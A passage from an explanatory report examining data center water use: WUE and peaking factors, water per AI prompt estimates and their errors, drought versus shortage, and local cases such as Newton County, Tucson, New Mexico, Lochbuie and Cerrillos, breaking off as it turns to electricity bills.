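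The choice of WUE matters even more. Cooley and Shimabuku cite an estimate of 1.8 for data centers that run AI, five times the national average. At 1.8, the example site consumes 417 million gallons a year, or 1.14 million a day, and withdraws about 1.5 million a day.

The explanation given for the higher number, that AI servers produce denser heat, seems doubtful as a general rule, because a kilowatt-hour of electricity turns into the same amount of heat whichever chip uses it. Evaporating a liter of water carries off about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing one kilowatt-hour takes about 1.5 liters. A site with a WUE of 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour therefore gets rid of nearly all its heat by evaporation, all year, including some heat from its own cooling equipment. Many AI sites won't work that way, because liquid-cooled chips can run warm. Masanet calculates that if the cooling fluid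 can enter the racks at 45°C (113°F), dry coolers are enough until the outside air passes about 40°C (104°F). The twelve companies whose disclosures Han and colleagues collected had average WUEs between 0.06 and 1.36. So 1.8 is a fair high case for a site whose cooling towers run all year, but it is probably too high as an average for AI.

The same peaking factor is too large for the higher figure, because a site that evaporates water in every season has a smaller summer peak relative to its average. Using it would give more than 9 million gallons on the hottest day, while a factor of 2.2, which is typical of such sites, gives about 3.4 million. Han and colleagues estimate that 100 MW of computers with evaporative cooling generally needs a reserved capacity of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day, and possibly more than 5 million in hot climates.

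Published WUE figures are not always comparable either. The original 2011 definition refers only to "annual water usage," without specifying withdrawal or consumption. The international standard has one category that counts all incoming water and another that adds the water used at power plants. If the example site counted withdrawals, its WUE would rise from 0.36 to 0.49. In *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, Koomey found that seven of the twenty largest operators publish no WUE. The others use a mixture of withdrawal, consumption and unstated methods. Amazon Web Services, which paid for the study, had the lowest WUE. That may well be right, but rankings of companies that count water differently deserve caution.

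WUE also leaves out the water that first fills a closed cooling loop, but the amount is small. Masanet estimates that filling one for 100 MW of computers takes about as much water as three to eight homes use indoors in a year.

### What large data centers report

Most operators publish water use as a company-wide total. Cooley and Shimabuku's brief for the Pacific Institute compiles the available figures for individual sites from Google's and Microsoft's reports and Han and colleagues' data. It covers 65 data centers around the world in 2024 or 2025. Their withdrawals ranged from 270 gallons a day to 3.9 million, with a median of 121,000 and a mean of 436,000.

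The mean is more than three times the median because a few sites use enormous amounts. The median is the better guide to what a single large data center might use, and the mean is better for estimating the total for many. The range is too wide for either to predict a particular project's use well. Consumption was between 10% and 94% of withdrawals at the 36 sites that reported both figures. About three-quarters of all the water was drinking water.

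The sources don't give the sites' sizes in megawatts, and a "site" may be one building or a whole campus, so it is impossible to tell whether the 3.9-million-gallon site is wasteful or just very big. The choice of companies also matters. Among the five hyperscale companies that Han and colleagues examined, one withdrew 72% of the water while using 35% of the computing electricity. A sample with more sites from the other four might show much lower water use.

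### The office building comparison

Citing a 2024 study by Virginia's legislative auditors, industry groups have told California legislators that most data centers use as much water as a large office building, or less. Cooley and Shimabuku tested the claim against a 2012 federal survey, in which office buildings of more than 200,000 square feet averaged 18,000 gallons a day. Of the 65 data centers they examined, 91% withdrew more than the office average. The median data center withdrew 6.7 times that average, and the three largest users averaged 172 times as much as an office building. The average large hospital used 74,000 gallons a day, and 72% of the data centers withdrew more than that.

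This test is imperfect because the office data are old and a campus of several data centers should probably not be compared with one office building. The original statement could also be true of Virginia, where many data centers use dry cooling. Counting "most data centers" gives a small leased building the same weight as a hyperscale campus. But the comparison is misleading when a developer uses it for a new hyperscale site with evaporative cooling. The example site, with an ordinary WUE, withdraws as much water as 17 large office buildings.

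Even a data center that withdrew as much water in a year as an office building would affect the water system differently. If each withdrew an average of 18,000 gallons a day, the office would consume about 1,800 gallons of that and the data center about 13,300. On the hottest day, the office might need 36,000 gallons, twice its average, and the data center about 108,000, six times its average.

Google compares its water consumption to that of golf courses, and defenders of AI often compare data centers' water use to the water needed to make hamburgers. Han and colleagues object that the hamburger's total includes rain that fell on the cattle feed, and that less than 2% of it may come from public water systems. Golf courses get about 10% or less of their water from drinking supplies. The objection is right if the concern is whether a town's treatment plant can meet demand, but weaker if the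 concern is how much water is left in a river or an aquifer, because a golf course that pumps untreated groundwater still depletes the aquifer.

### The hottest day

Water utilities size their treatment plants, pumps and pipes for the day of highest demand, with a margin for fires and heat waves. A data center's peaking factor, the ratio of its highest daily water use to its average daily use, can therefore matter more to a town than its annual total. Han and colleagues gathered the available evidence, which varies in quality.

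| Where | Peaking factor | How they got it |
|---|---|---|
| One site in Phoenix with cooling towers | At least 2.2 | Monthly records, adjusted upward to estimate the highest day |
| The Dalles, Oregon, cooling towers | 2.2 | Measured for the part of the water system where a data center is the main user |
| One hyperscale site in Iowa, evaporation only in hot weather | At least 6.5 | Monthly utility records, adjusted upward in the same way |
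| All data centers served by Prince William Water, Virginia | 10 | Measured in 2024 |
| One AI site in Wisconsin, very little evaporation | Over 30 | Requested capacity divided by expected average use |
| Other water users, combined | 1.5 to 2.5 | Typical range |

The sites with the highest factors often use the least water over the year. The company behind the planned Wisconsin site expects to need water for cooling for at most 480 hours (20 days) a year. It expects to use an average of only about 23,000 gallons a day, but it asked for 700,000 gallons of daily capacity. Companies may ask for more than they will ever use, to prepare for extreme heat or leave room for expansion, so factors from planning documents probably overstate real peaks, though the utility still has to set aside the capacity.

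Han and colleagues estimate that American data centers withdrew 68 to 79 million gallons of water on an average day in 2024. They project that the average will rise to between 223 and 402 million gallons a day in 2030 if computing keeps growing fast and water efficiency doesn't improve. The 2030 range equals 0.6 to 1.1% of the roughly 35.4 billion gallons that public water systems now withdraw each day.

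Han and colleagues estimate the capacity that data centers need by multiplying those averages by a peaking factor of 4.5. This gives 306 to 357 million gallons a day in 2024 and 1,003 to 1,809 million in 2030. Utilities would therefore have to add 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of capacity, or 227 to 604 million if water use per kilowatt-hour falls by 10% every year.

The small share and the large capacity figure therefore come from the same calculation. The first averages demand over the year and the country, and the second adds up what each site would reserve for its own worst day. A national surplus does little for an individual town because water is hard to move long distances and most of the country's 50,000 community water systems are small. In the last federal survey of spare treatment capacity, in 2006, systems serving 10,001 to 50,000 people had an average of 0.84 million gallons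 a day to spare, less than half of what the example site would need. Systems serving more than half a million people had an average of 9.4 million, enough for five such sites. Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, calculated that peak demand at ten American sites ranged from 0.2% to 134% of the host utility's capacity.

The projection itself depends heavily on a few assumptions:

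- **The peaking factor.** Every capacity figure is proportional to it. A study of the Washington area's water supply, by an interstate commission for the Potomac River, put the combined factor for Northern Virginia's data centers at 3.5 to 3.7. With 3.6 in place of 4.5, the new capacity falls to between 560 and 1,160 million gallons a day.
- **Growth.** The growth rates come from a 2024 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Extended to 2030, they imply that data centers will use roughly 415 to 935 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. The laboratory's newer estimate is 649 billion, with a range of 521 to 843 billion, according to Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. The middle of the water projection still looks reasonable, and its two ends now look less likely.
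- **Colocation companies.** They account for nearly 60% of the projected new capacity, but the data on their water use come from seven firms with about 22% of the colocation load.
- **Efficiency.** The lower range assumes that sites use less water and keep the same peaking factor. A site that saves water by evaporating it only on the hottest days will have a higher factor, as Han and colleagues say themselves. Their lower range is probably too low if companies save water this way. It may be about right if many of them give up evaporation entirely.

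Han and colleagues compare the new capacity, a peak figure, with New York City's average supply of about 1,000 million gallons a day. On an average day in 2030, data centers would withdraw 155 to 323 million gallons more than in 2024, or 16 to 32% of what New York uses. The comparison helps show how much water infrastructure would be needed but exaggerates how much water would be withdrawn.

The capacity is also expensive. From 17 water projects, Han and colleagues estimate that each million gallons of daily capacity costs $10 million to $40 million. At that rate, capacity for the example site would cost about $18 million to $74 million, and part of it would sit idle for most of the year. Storage tanks can reduce a peak that lasts a few hours, but they help much less in a heat wave that lasts weeks.

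### Water used to make the electricity

Cooley and Shimabuku cite studies in which a data center's indirect water consumption is 2.4 to 12 times its direct consumption. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) uses Berkeley Lab's figure of 12. Guidi and Dominici estimate a ratio of about three, with all 472 sites together consuming 74 billion liters a year on site and 226 billion through their electricity use.

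Much of the disagreement is about how much of the evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs to attribute to electricity. Researchers can count all the evaporation or only the amount beyond what the land lost before the dam, and they can attribute it all to electricity or divide it among electricity, irrigation, flood control and recreation. In one American dataset that Masanet describes, estimates of hydropower's water consumption range from 4.3 to 84 liters per kilowatt-hour depending on these choices. Guidi and Dominici use 8 liters. When they set hydropower's consumption to zero, their estimate of the water consumed to generate electricity falls by 43%, to about 1.7 times the water consumed on site.

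Zero is probably closer than the larger numbers to the reservoir evaporation a new data center causes, because the reservoir already exists and evaporates the same amount whether or not a new customer connects to the grid. The larger numbers make more sense for dividing the whole power system's water among its users, but that is not what most people want to know when someone proposes a data center nearby.

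Masanet shows how much such choices can change a national total. Published studies make different assumptions about the amount of computing, WUE and the water needed for electricity. The lowest assumptions together imply that American data centers will consume about 400 billion liters in 2030, while the highest imply 9.7 trillion, 24 times as much. The highest assumption about water for electricity is based on power plant data from 1995 to 2000.

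Indirect water use also occurs in different places from on-site use. Guidi and Dominici find that the heaviest on-site consumption in water-stressed areas is mainly in the West and the south-central states. The heaviest use for electricity is often in the East, and three grid regions account for 59% of it. Their method assigns every site the same WUE, so the results reflect where data centers are concentrated more than how each one is cooled. Still, on-site and indirect use draw on different water supplies, so no single community experiences the combined total. Most of the water power plants use isn't drinking water either, so it matters little to a town worried about its treatment plant, but a state planning new gas or nuclear plants has to account for it.

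Indirect water use matters for the promise of "zero water" cooling because dry cooling uses more electricity. Han and colleagues compare two Nevada sites owned by one company and find that the one relying mostly on dry cooling used about 6 to 10% more electricity for the same computing. A 10% increase at the example site would be 97 million kilowatt-hours a year, and generating it would consume 28 to 50 million gallons of water, depending on whether reservoirs are counted. Dry cooling would save 83 million gallons on site, so it would still save water overall unless each extra kilowatt-hour took more than about 3.2 liters to generate.

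### The bottle of water

The claim that a chatbot uses a bottle of water for each answer comes from a much smaller estimate. In *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues estimated that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, consumed a 500-milliliter bottle of water for roughly every 10 to 50 medium-length responses, depending on when and where it ran. They assumed that each response used about 4 watt-hours of electricity and multiplied that by the water consumed per watt-hour at the data center and at power plants. For an average American location, this came to about 2 milliliters per response at the data center and at least 13 at power plants, or about 30 responses per bottle.

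In September 2024 the Washington Post published a new estimate, made with Shaolei Ren, one of the researchers behind the GPT-3 estimate. It estimated that GPT-4, a larger model, consumed 519 milliliters of water to write one 100-word email. Other outlets repeated the figure within days. Crouse (2024), in *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle*, reported the Post's number accurately. Tom's Hardware's *Using GPT-4 to generate 100 words consumes up to 3 bottles* used the highest state figure, 1,408 milliliters for Washington State. The estimate for Texas was 235. Washington's figure is high because the state gets most of its electricity from dams. In the GPT-3 estimate, leaving out reservoir evaporation cuts the state's figure from 47.5 to 5.5 milliliters per response.

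As people shared the claim, they shortened "a 100-word email from GPT-4" to "a prompt," and many assumed that all the water went into cooling the data center. People also still use the older estimate of 10 to 50 responses per bottle, though the model it described has been retired. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) applies it to "AI responses" in general.

The method for GPT-4 was apparently the same as for GPT-3, but the electricity figure rose from 4 watt-hours to 140. Ren did not publish the calculation. The blogger Masley tried to reconstruct it from an interview and a later paper in *I might have found the specific way*. In this reconstruction, Ren started from about 5 watt-hours for an email written by Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). GPT-4 was rumored to have 1.8 trillion, about 26 times as many, and multiplying the electricity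 by 26 gives about 133 watt-hours.

Masley identifies several likely errors:

- GPT-4 was reportedly built so that only about 280 billion parameters worked on each piece of text. That makes it four times the size of the Llama model for this purpose, an error of about 6 times.
- The starting figure came from tests on servers that were far less efficient than commercial ones, by 4 to 20 times according to a later Microsoft paper.
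- Energy for longer answers was scaled up too steeply, and a figure for about 150 words seems to have ended up attached to 100. Each of these adds about 1.5 times.

Multiplied together, the errors come to between 54 and 270 times, which would put the true figure at 0.5 to 2.6 watt-hours.

Masley's reconstruction is a guess about someone else's unpublished work, OpenAI has never confirmed GPT-4's design, and the errors may overlap. But a simpler check also suggests that 140 watt-hours is too high. The servers that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts, so one email would have had to occupy an entire server for 50 seconds to use that much energy. In practice, such a server answers many people at once and takes a few seconds for each. The bottle-per-email figure is almost certainly far too high, even if Masley is wrong about how it arose.

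In 2025, companies began publishing their own figures for water use per prompt. Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.26 milliliters, or about five drops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT query used about 0.3 milliliters but did not explain how the number was calculated. At Google's rate, a half-liter bottle of water would cover more than 1,900 prompts.

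Google's number includes only the water used for cooling, as *Expert Assessment* (2025) points out. If indirect use is 2.4 to 12 times as large, the combined figure is about 0.9 to 3.4 milliliters per prompt, or 150 to 570 prompts per bottle. Google's number also leaves out the water used to make the chips. It is a median for text prompts, so half of them use more, and it doesn't cover images, video or software agents that work for hours on one request. Akinade and colleagues cite estimates from under 4 to more than 200 milliliters per query for different models, a range that suggests outsiders can check very little.

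*How Hungry is AI?* (2025) projected that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chatbot model, would consume 1.3 to 1.6 billion liters of water in 2025, which it compared to the yearly drinking water of almost 1.2 million people. The comparison sounds alarming partly because people drink only a small share of the water they use. The upper estimate is about what the 100 MW example site would consume in a year at a WUE of 1.8.

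A data center can use a lot of water even though each prompt uses very little. At 0.26 milliliters per prompt, the 228,000 gallons the example site consumes daily would cover about 3.3 billion prompts. A person who gives up chatbots therefore saves almost no water, but the town that hosts the servers still has to supply the site.

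## Whether data centers cause or worsen drought and shortage

Whether a town can supply a data center with water depends partly on the weather. In mid-April 2026, more than 61% of the contiguous United States was in drought, the most for that time of year since the federal Drought Monitor began in 2000, The Associated Press (2026) reported. Many people link drought to data centers. Tan wrote in a 2025 New York Times story, *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door*, that homebuilders near Phoenix had paused work "because of droughts exacerbated by data centers."

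The popular argument that data centers cause or worsen drought is flawed because it treats drought and shortage as the same thing. Its supporters point out that many planned sites are in drought areas, which is true, and that data centers use a lot of water, which is true of some. *Fact-checking Florida governor candidate James Fishback on AI data center water* (Putterman, 2026) found the candidate's figure of 500,000 gallons a day about right for a typical mid-sized data center, but many large sites use far less.

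### Drought, water stress and shortage

A drought is a period of unusually dry conditions, regardless of demand for water. The Drought Monitor's weekly map (e.g., Fuchs and Bilotta, 2026) grades drought from moderate to exceptional and has a lower "abnormally dry" category that doesn't count as drought. Water stress is high demand relative to an area's renewable supply, so a crowded area can be stressed even in a wet year. A water shortage occurs when a supplier can't meet its users' demand. Its ability to do so depends on reservoirs, pipes, treatment plants and legal rights as well as rain.

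Drought in Colorado did not bring water shortages everywhere in 2026. The state was under a drought emergency in June, according to Boulder County's *Data Centers and Detention Centers* (2026). Yet in April, Greeley's water board had declared an adequate water year and allowed normal lawn watering until the end of October, according to the City of Greeley's *Greeley Water and Sewer Board Declares Adequate Water Year, Urges Wise Stewardship* (2026). Greeley gets part of its supply from the Colorado-Big Thompson Project, a federal system of reservoirs and tunnels. The town of Walden allowed only household use from August 1 because its water plant was at half capacity, according to the Town of Walden's *Level 4 Water Restriction* (2026). The notice doesn't give the reason for the reduced capacity, and a mechanical failure could have led to the same restrictions in a wet summer.

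A data center uses far too little water to change how dry a region is. One inch of rain on one square mile is about 17 million gallons. The 100 MW example site from the previous section consumes 83 million gallons a year. Spread over a county of 500 square miles, that is a hundredth of an inch of rain. At the high estimate for AI sites, it would be a twentieth of an inch.

Data centers can contribute to drought through the greenhouse gases emitted to generate their electricity, as Jeffrey (2026), the mayor of Lochbuie, Colorado, argues in *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too*. But these gases mix through the whole atmosphere, so their effect on Lochbuie's snowpack is the same wherever the data center is. The emissions are a reason to worry about the size of the industry, but a town doesn't reduce them by sending a project elsewhere.

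Heavy pumping can lower a stream or water table in a way that neighbors can't easily tell from drought. If that is what people mean by making a drought worse, they are right that it can happen. Whether it will depends partly on who else is pumping from the same source, which a drought map doesn't show.

### What the siting figures show

In June 2026 the Guardian compared the locations of 809 planned American data centers with federal drought data and found that 517 of them, or 64%, were on land that had been in drought during the past year. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones* called these places "areas with water shortages," but the drought data don't measure shortages.

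Data centers that don't exist yet can't have caused the drought, but the finding could still show that developers favor dry places, or at least don't avoid them. If developers had chosen 809 sites at random across the contiguous states, about 495 would have been in drought in mid-April, with a standard deviation of about 14. The Guardian counted 517, which is only slightly more. Real data centers also cluster, often with several in one county, which makes the count vary more, so chance could easily account for the difference.

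This test is rough because the 61% covers one week in April, while the Guardian's 64% covers a year. If the Guardian counted sites that were in drought at any time that year, random siting would give more than 61%, and perhaps more than 64%, because drought moves around. If it counted only sites in drought all year, random siting would give less than 61%, and 64% would be a real excess. Tom's Hardware's wording fits either reading.

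Land area is also a poor guide to where developers might build, because three-quarters of planned data centers are in the South and Midwest. In April, 97% of the Southeast was in drought, compared with two-thirds of the West. Georgia, a popular state for new data centers, had its driest September-to-March period since records began in 1895, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Widespread Record US Drought Threatens Rural Livelihoods and Food Affordability*. Almost any site in the Southeast would have counted as a drought site that spring, so the Guardian's figure mostly reflects how widespread the drought was.

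Data centers already in operation are a better comparison. If about the same share of them was in drought that year, developers haven't moved toward dry places, but if the share was much lower, they may have.

Bloomberg's May 2025 analysis is better evidence because it uses water stress, which lasts longer than a drought. UNI's *US data centers drain water from areas that need it most* gives the full finding: about two-thirds of the American data centers built or in development since 2022 are in areas of high water stress, and five states have 72% of those. The data came from the World Resources Institute, a nonprofit, and the market research firm DC Byte, according to *As AI Data Centers Sprout, Water Worries Grow in Drought-Prone Regions*. That article's title refers to drought instead of water stress, and GIJN's guide for journalists, *Techniques for Investigating Data Centers*, omits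 the words "in development."

| Analysis | Data centers | Condition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian, 2026 | 809 planned in the United States | Drought in the past year | 64% |
| Bloomberg, 2025 | Built or in development in the United States since 2022 | High water stress | About two-thirds |
| S&P Global | 9,055 worldwide | High water stress | 43% |

Bloomberg's two-thirds figure also needs a base rate. Water stress is demand divided by supply, so places with many people and businesses tend to score high, and data centers often go to such places. The 43% in S&P Global's *Beneath the surface* suggests that new American sites are more often in stressed areas than data centers worldwide, but the two analyses use different lists of sites. Bloomberg also found a 70% increase in new AI data centers in stressed areas compared with the previous three years. The whole industry was growing,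 so the number could have risen without any change in the share built in stressed areas.

Bloomberg's finding has clearer consequences than the Guardian's, though. A data center in a stressed area adds demand where demand is already high, for as long as it runs. How much it adds depends on its cooling, which neither analysis measures. Both analyses also leave out water used off site. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that cooling will account for about 4% of the additional water AI needs by 2050, power generation about 54%, and chip factories 42%. Three TSMC chip factories in Phoenix are projected to need a total of 16.4 million gallons a day, though the company recycles much of its water.

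### How a data center can make a shortage worse

Most large data centers buy treated water from a public supplier, which may have little to spare. Norwalk, Iowa, a city of about 15,000 people, had 0.65 million gallons a day reserved for new industrial users in March 2026, according to Han and colleagues. More than half of California's urban water suppliers report no surplus over the year, and one in five of those with monthly data expects a shortage in at least one month. According to a county record in Virginia, expanding one data center's supply from 2 to 8 million gallons a day would leave less water for other places and impair their development.

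A water supplier can refuse to serve a data center or make it wait. Han and colleagues describe a site in Indiana that may not run at full capacity until 2031, when new water infrastructure should be ready. The company bears that delay, and residents don't go short. The risk of shortage is greater when officials promise water before they can deliver it, or commit the spare capacity that would have covered a heat wave.

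Nobody keeps such a margin in an aquifer that many landowners share. Every well lowers the water table around it, and a big user can leave a neighbor's shallower well dry. Few data centers have their own wells, but some of their suppliers pump groundwater. Tan reports that contractors on some large projects also pump groundwater out of the surrounding area before building, which they call dewatering.

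In most Western states, access to water also depends on the date of the water right. In a dry year, holders of older (senior) rights get their full share before holders of newer (junior) rights get anything. A town with junior rights loses supply early, and its households then share what is left with any data center it serves. A data center company that buys senior rights is among the last to lose water, after farms and towns with newer rights.

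Contracts matter most during a shortage, when a curtailment clause lets a supplier cut a customer's water. Without one, the supplier has to get the savings from its other customers. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used 355 million gallons in 2021, about a quarter of the city's total, according to Fortune (2026). If a city in that position had to cut its total use by 20% and couldn't reduce the data centers' supply, its other customers would have to cut their use by 27%.

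Data center operators may also ask for more water as summers get hotter. Amazon, citing heat waves, asked the government of Aragon, in Spain, to raise the permitted water use of its three data centers there by 48% (Hao 2025). But a data center that can switch to dry cooling, and is contractually required to, could be easier to manage in a drought than a subdivision full of lawns.

### Farms and golf courses

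The usual reply is that farms and golf courses use far more water. Mahmood (2026) makes this argument in *The Data Center Water Use Hoax*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. American data centers consumed between 200 and 580 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, depending on the estimation method, which is at most 0.44% of the roughly 132 billion gallons consumed nationwide. Irrigation consumes more than 100 times as much as data centers. In Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, Mahmood expected data centers to use about 900 million gallons in 2025 and golf courses 29 billion.

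The arithmetic is sound, except that a quoted line puts data centers at 0.12% of "the country's" water use when the numbers fit only the county's. But comparing data centers with golf courses and farms doesn't help a town that is short of treatment capacity. Most golf courses don't use the town's treated water, and closing a farm that takes untreated water from a canal wouldn't let the town treat more water.

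The comparison is fair if a data center and a farm draw on the same river or aquifer. An irrigated acre in the West commonly takes at least two acre-feet a year. (An acre-foot, the water that covers an acre to a depth of one foot, is about 326,000 gallons.) The example site consumes as much water as about 130 such acres. Building it on an irrigated farm larger than that would reduce local water use, as long as nobody used the farm's water somewhere else, but building it on forest or dry pasture would increase local use.

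Timing weakens the rebuttal a little. Crops and cooling both need the most water in hot weather, but a farmer with annual crops can leave a field unplanted in a dry year, often for payment, while a data center without backup cooling has no similar option.

Mahmood adds that data centers in Maricopa County bring in 50 times as much tax revenue per gallon as golf courses. This is an argument about who should get scarce water, and people may reasonably prefer that it go to farms. Mahmood also writes that AI infrastructure hasn't raised water prices anywhere in America. Opponents would cite Newton County, Georgia, as a counterexample.

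### Newton County, Georgia

Beverly and Jeff Morris live about 1,000 feet from a Meta data center in Newton County, east of Atlanta, and get their water from a private well. Months after construction began in 2018, Tan reported, their dishwasher, washing machine and toilet stopped working, and later some taps went dry. Jeff Morris traced the trouble to sediment. Three of their neighbors have also had well problems. At a hearing in 2026, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez held up a jar of the Morrises' brown water and said that the only difference between it and clean water was a data center.

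The Georgia families suing Meta allege that clearing, blasting and digging for its data center disturbed the aquifer and filled their wells with silt, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia families sue Meta, accuse its data center of tainting their water* (2026). People often describe the case instead as a data center using up a family's water. Meta says that all the water for building and running the site comes from the local utility, which relies on a reservoir. If that is right, the servers' water use can't have dried up the families' taps, though the construction might have.

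Nobody has established whether Meta's data center damaged the plaintiffs' wells. Meta says a study it commissioned found groundwater flowing away from their land. The agency that manages the industrial park did no well study before construction, so there are no earlier measurements for comparison. The timing of the damage would be good evidence, but Tan's story gives two different starting points, one within months of groundbreaking in 2018 and the other soon after Meta cleared the forest in 2019. The Environmental Protection Agency has said that neither it nor Georgia regulates private wells, so no regulator is likely to settle the matter. An independent groundwater study and records from wells farther away would help.

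Newton County's public water supply is a separate issue. Meta's site uses about 10% of the county's water, and data centers like it typically use about 500,000 gallons a day, which implies a county total of around 5 million gallons a day. Mike Hopkins, who runs the Newton County Water and Sewerage Authority, said that nine more companies had applied to build, some asking for as much as 6 million gallons a day. "We just don't have the water," Hopkins told Tan. According to a 2024 report, the county was on track for a water deficit by 2030. The mayor of Mansfield, a town in the county, said that water rates would rise 33% in two years.

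These warnings come from people who know the system, but they are about requests and forecasts, and requests often shrink. Slides by Georgia Water Planning, a state program, list requests of up to 9 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling and 5,000 to 50,000 for closed-loop designs. According to the notes, developers have since scaled back many of the largest requests. Johnson cites a developer in metro Atlanta that cut a speculative request by 96%, from 9 million gallons to 0.39 million.

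The City of Covington's *One Water Resources Analysis* notes that the county's water producer also supplies several neighboring communities, so data centers aren't the only demand on its water. Tan doesn't say how much of the projected deficit or the rate increase comes from data centers and how much from population growth or old equipment. Newton County therefore doesn't disprove Mahmood's claim about prices, but it makes the claim's certainty hard to justify, because a utility that has to spend more than $250 million on upgrades, partly to serve new industry, will need to recover the money from someone.

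### Tucson's Project Blue

Project Blue was a plan for a large data center campus just outside Tucson, Arizona. The developer proposed to cool it mainly with reclaimed wastewater and to pay for a pipeline. Residents objected to giving so much water to one customer in a desert city. In August 2025 the city council voted unanimously not to annex the site, so it couldn't get city water. The developer then switched to a design that needs far less water but more electricity.

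The Tucson case has little in common with the wells in Newton County, though Fortune presents both as part of a national pattern. Nobody in Tucson had lost water, and the city was still deciding whether to commit it. Using reclaimed water would have spared the drinking supply, but Tucson already puts it on parks and golf courses and could find other uses for the rest. The original design never ran, so how much water it would have needed on the hottest days is unknown.

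### Project Jupiter, New Mexico

Oracle and OpenAI are building Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus near the Mexican border with 2.5 gigawatts of its own power generation. Gioino (2026) reports in *New Mexico is in a historic drought* that the lower Rio Grande is a dry, sandy riverbed for most of the year and that the aquifer beneath it falls by more than a foot a year. The share of New Mexico in moderate drought rose from 35% to 71% during 2025, while the campus was still far from complete.

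The developers bought a sod farm's existing rights to 2,400 acre-feet of water a year, or about 2.1 million gallons a day. An early report put the project's needs at close to a million gallons a day, less than half of that. Oracle then replaced the planned gas turbines with fuel cells, and now says the data center and its power system together will use about 11 million gallons of non-potable water. Gioino gives no period for this figure, but it can't be daily, since that would be five times what the farm's rights allow. If it is annual, it is 1.4% of the farm's allotment.

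State Engineer Elizabeth Anderson, who oversees water rights, said that the project was putting an existing right to a different use and wouldn't take water from farmers. That is true of the neighboring farms, though the right belonged to a farm until its owner sold it. If Oracle's number is correct, the farm comparison holds here, and pumping should fall.

The developers might leave the other 98.6% of the right unused, sell it, or use it for a later phase. How much the sod farm actually pumped is also unclear, because the right sets only a maximum. If the farm used much less than its full right, the new owners could legally pump more than it did. The aquifer is already falling, so even unchanged pumping would continue the decline.

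### Lochbuie, Colorado

Lochbuie's five-year moratorium on data centers is the longest in Colorado (Wilson, 2026, *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data center development*). Jeffrey, the mayor, says residents were worried about their water and that one large data center can use as much water as the whole town. The town's water system relies on groundwater and serves about 6,830 people, according to Tap Safety Report, a website that summarizes federal data. At 100 gallons each per day, the planning figure on Georgia's slides, they would use about 680,000 gallons a day.

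The mayor's comparison is therefore right for a large site with evaporative cooling. The example site would take less than half the town's amount on an average day and nearly three times that amount on its hottest day. A closed-loop site in the range that Georgia Water Planning gives would take 1 to 7% of the town's amount.

Jeffrey's op-ed doesn't mention any application to build in Lochbuie, so there was no design to examine. Soon after the vote, neighboring Brighton announced a proposal, which the developer later withdrew. Jeffrey argues that a town boundary wouldn't have protected Lochbuie's water. That would be a serious point if the Brighton site had planned to draw on the same aquifer, but Jeffrey doesn't say that it had. Greeley's year of adequate supply doesn't resolve the worry about Lochbuie's water, because Greeley could rely on imported surface water and Lochbuie pumps its own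 water.

Weld County responded to the same risk by allowing data centers in its unincorporated areas only if developers prove that they have water (Weld County, 2026). That rule targets the water objection more closely than a moratorium does, but Jeffrey also cites noise, pollution and the small number of jobs, which proof of water does not address.

### Google's project in Chile

The best-known error in this debate is about a Google data center proposed for Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in greater Santiago. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that the data center could need more than a thousand times as much water as the municipality's entire population (WIRED, 2025). After the blogger Andy Masley questioned the number, Hao traced the error to a Chilean government document that labeled residential water use in liters when the figures were in cubic meters,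 which are a thousand times larger.

Hao's corrected claim is that the data center could use more water than all the residents. Google's environmental filing allowed for up to 169 liters a second, or 5.33 billion liters a year, which is 4.5% more than the 5.10 billion liters residents used in 2019. To exceed the residents' use, the site would have to draw about its permitted maximum all year. Hao defends using the maximum, arguing that any discount would be a guess and that companies can ask for more later.

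Masley's *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* puts the ratio at about 0.22 and the site's share of the municipal system at 3%. Masley writes that the data center is "actually using" this much, though it was only a proposal. The estimate is still plausible. If the maximum is the demand on the hottest day, the peaking factor of 4.5 that Han and colleagues assume nationally gives a ratio of 0.23. A factor of 2.2, typical of cooling towers that run all year, gives 0.47.

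On these figures, the data center would have used between about a fifth and a half as much water as the homes of 88,000 people. That is a lot for one building, and opponents in Cerrillos had a case without the thousandfold claim. But the risk of shortage depends more on the data center's share of the local water system than on how its use compares with residents'. By Masley's numbers, it would use 3% of the system's water on average and about 14% when drawing its permitted maximum.

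## Whether data centers raise other people's electricity bills

A data center usually takes its water from one local system, but its electricity use can change bills across several states. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports that higher electricity prices and the risk of blackouts were Americans' top concerns about data centers in a January 2026 poll. Opponents say everyone else pays for the power plants and lines that data centers need. Companies reply that a big new customer lowers other people's rates by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. Either can happen, depending on how much spare capacity the grid has and how much the data center's contract requires it to pay.

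### What a bill pays for

Supply, the cost of the electricity itself, makes up about 30 to 50% of a household's bill, the Yale economist Kenneth Gillingham told the fact-checking site PolitiFact for McCullough's *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?* (2026). The rest pays for long-distance transmission lines, local distribution lines and taxes. A large new user can change the total in several ways:

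- **Wholesale energy prices.** Grid operators run the cheapest available plants first, and the most expensive plant they need sets the price for all of them. More demand brings in costlier plants.
- **Capacity payments.** In some regions, power plants also earn money for promising to be available when demand peaks. These payments rise when plants are scarce.
- **New lines and plants.** A utility recovers what it spends on construction from its customers over decades, usually with a state regulator's approval.
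- **Spreading of fixed costs.** Much of the grid costs the same however much power flows through it. If sales grow, each kilowatt-hour has to cover less of that cost.

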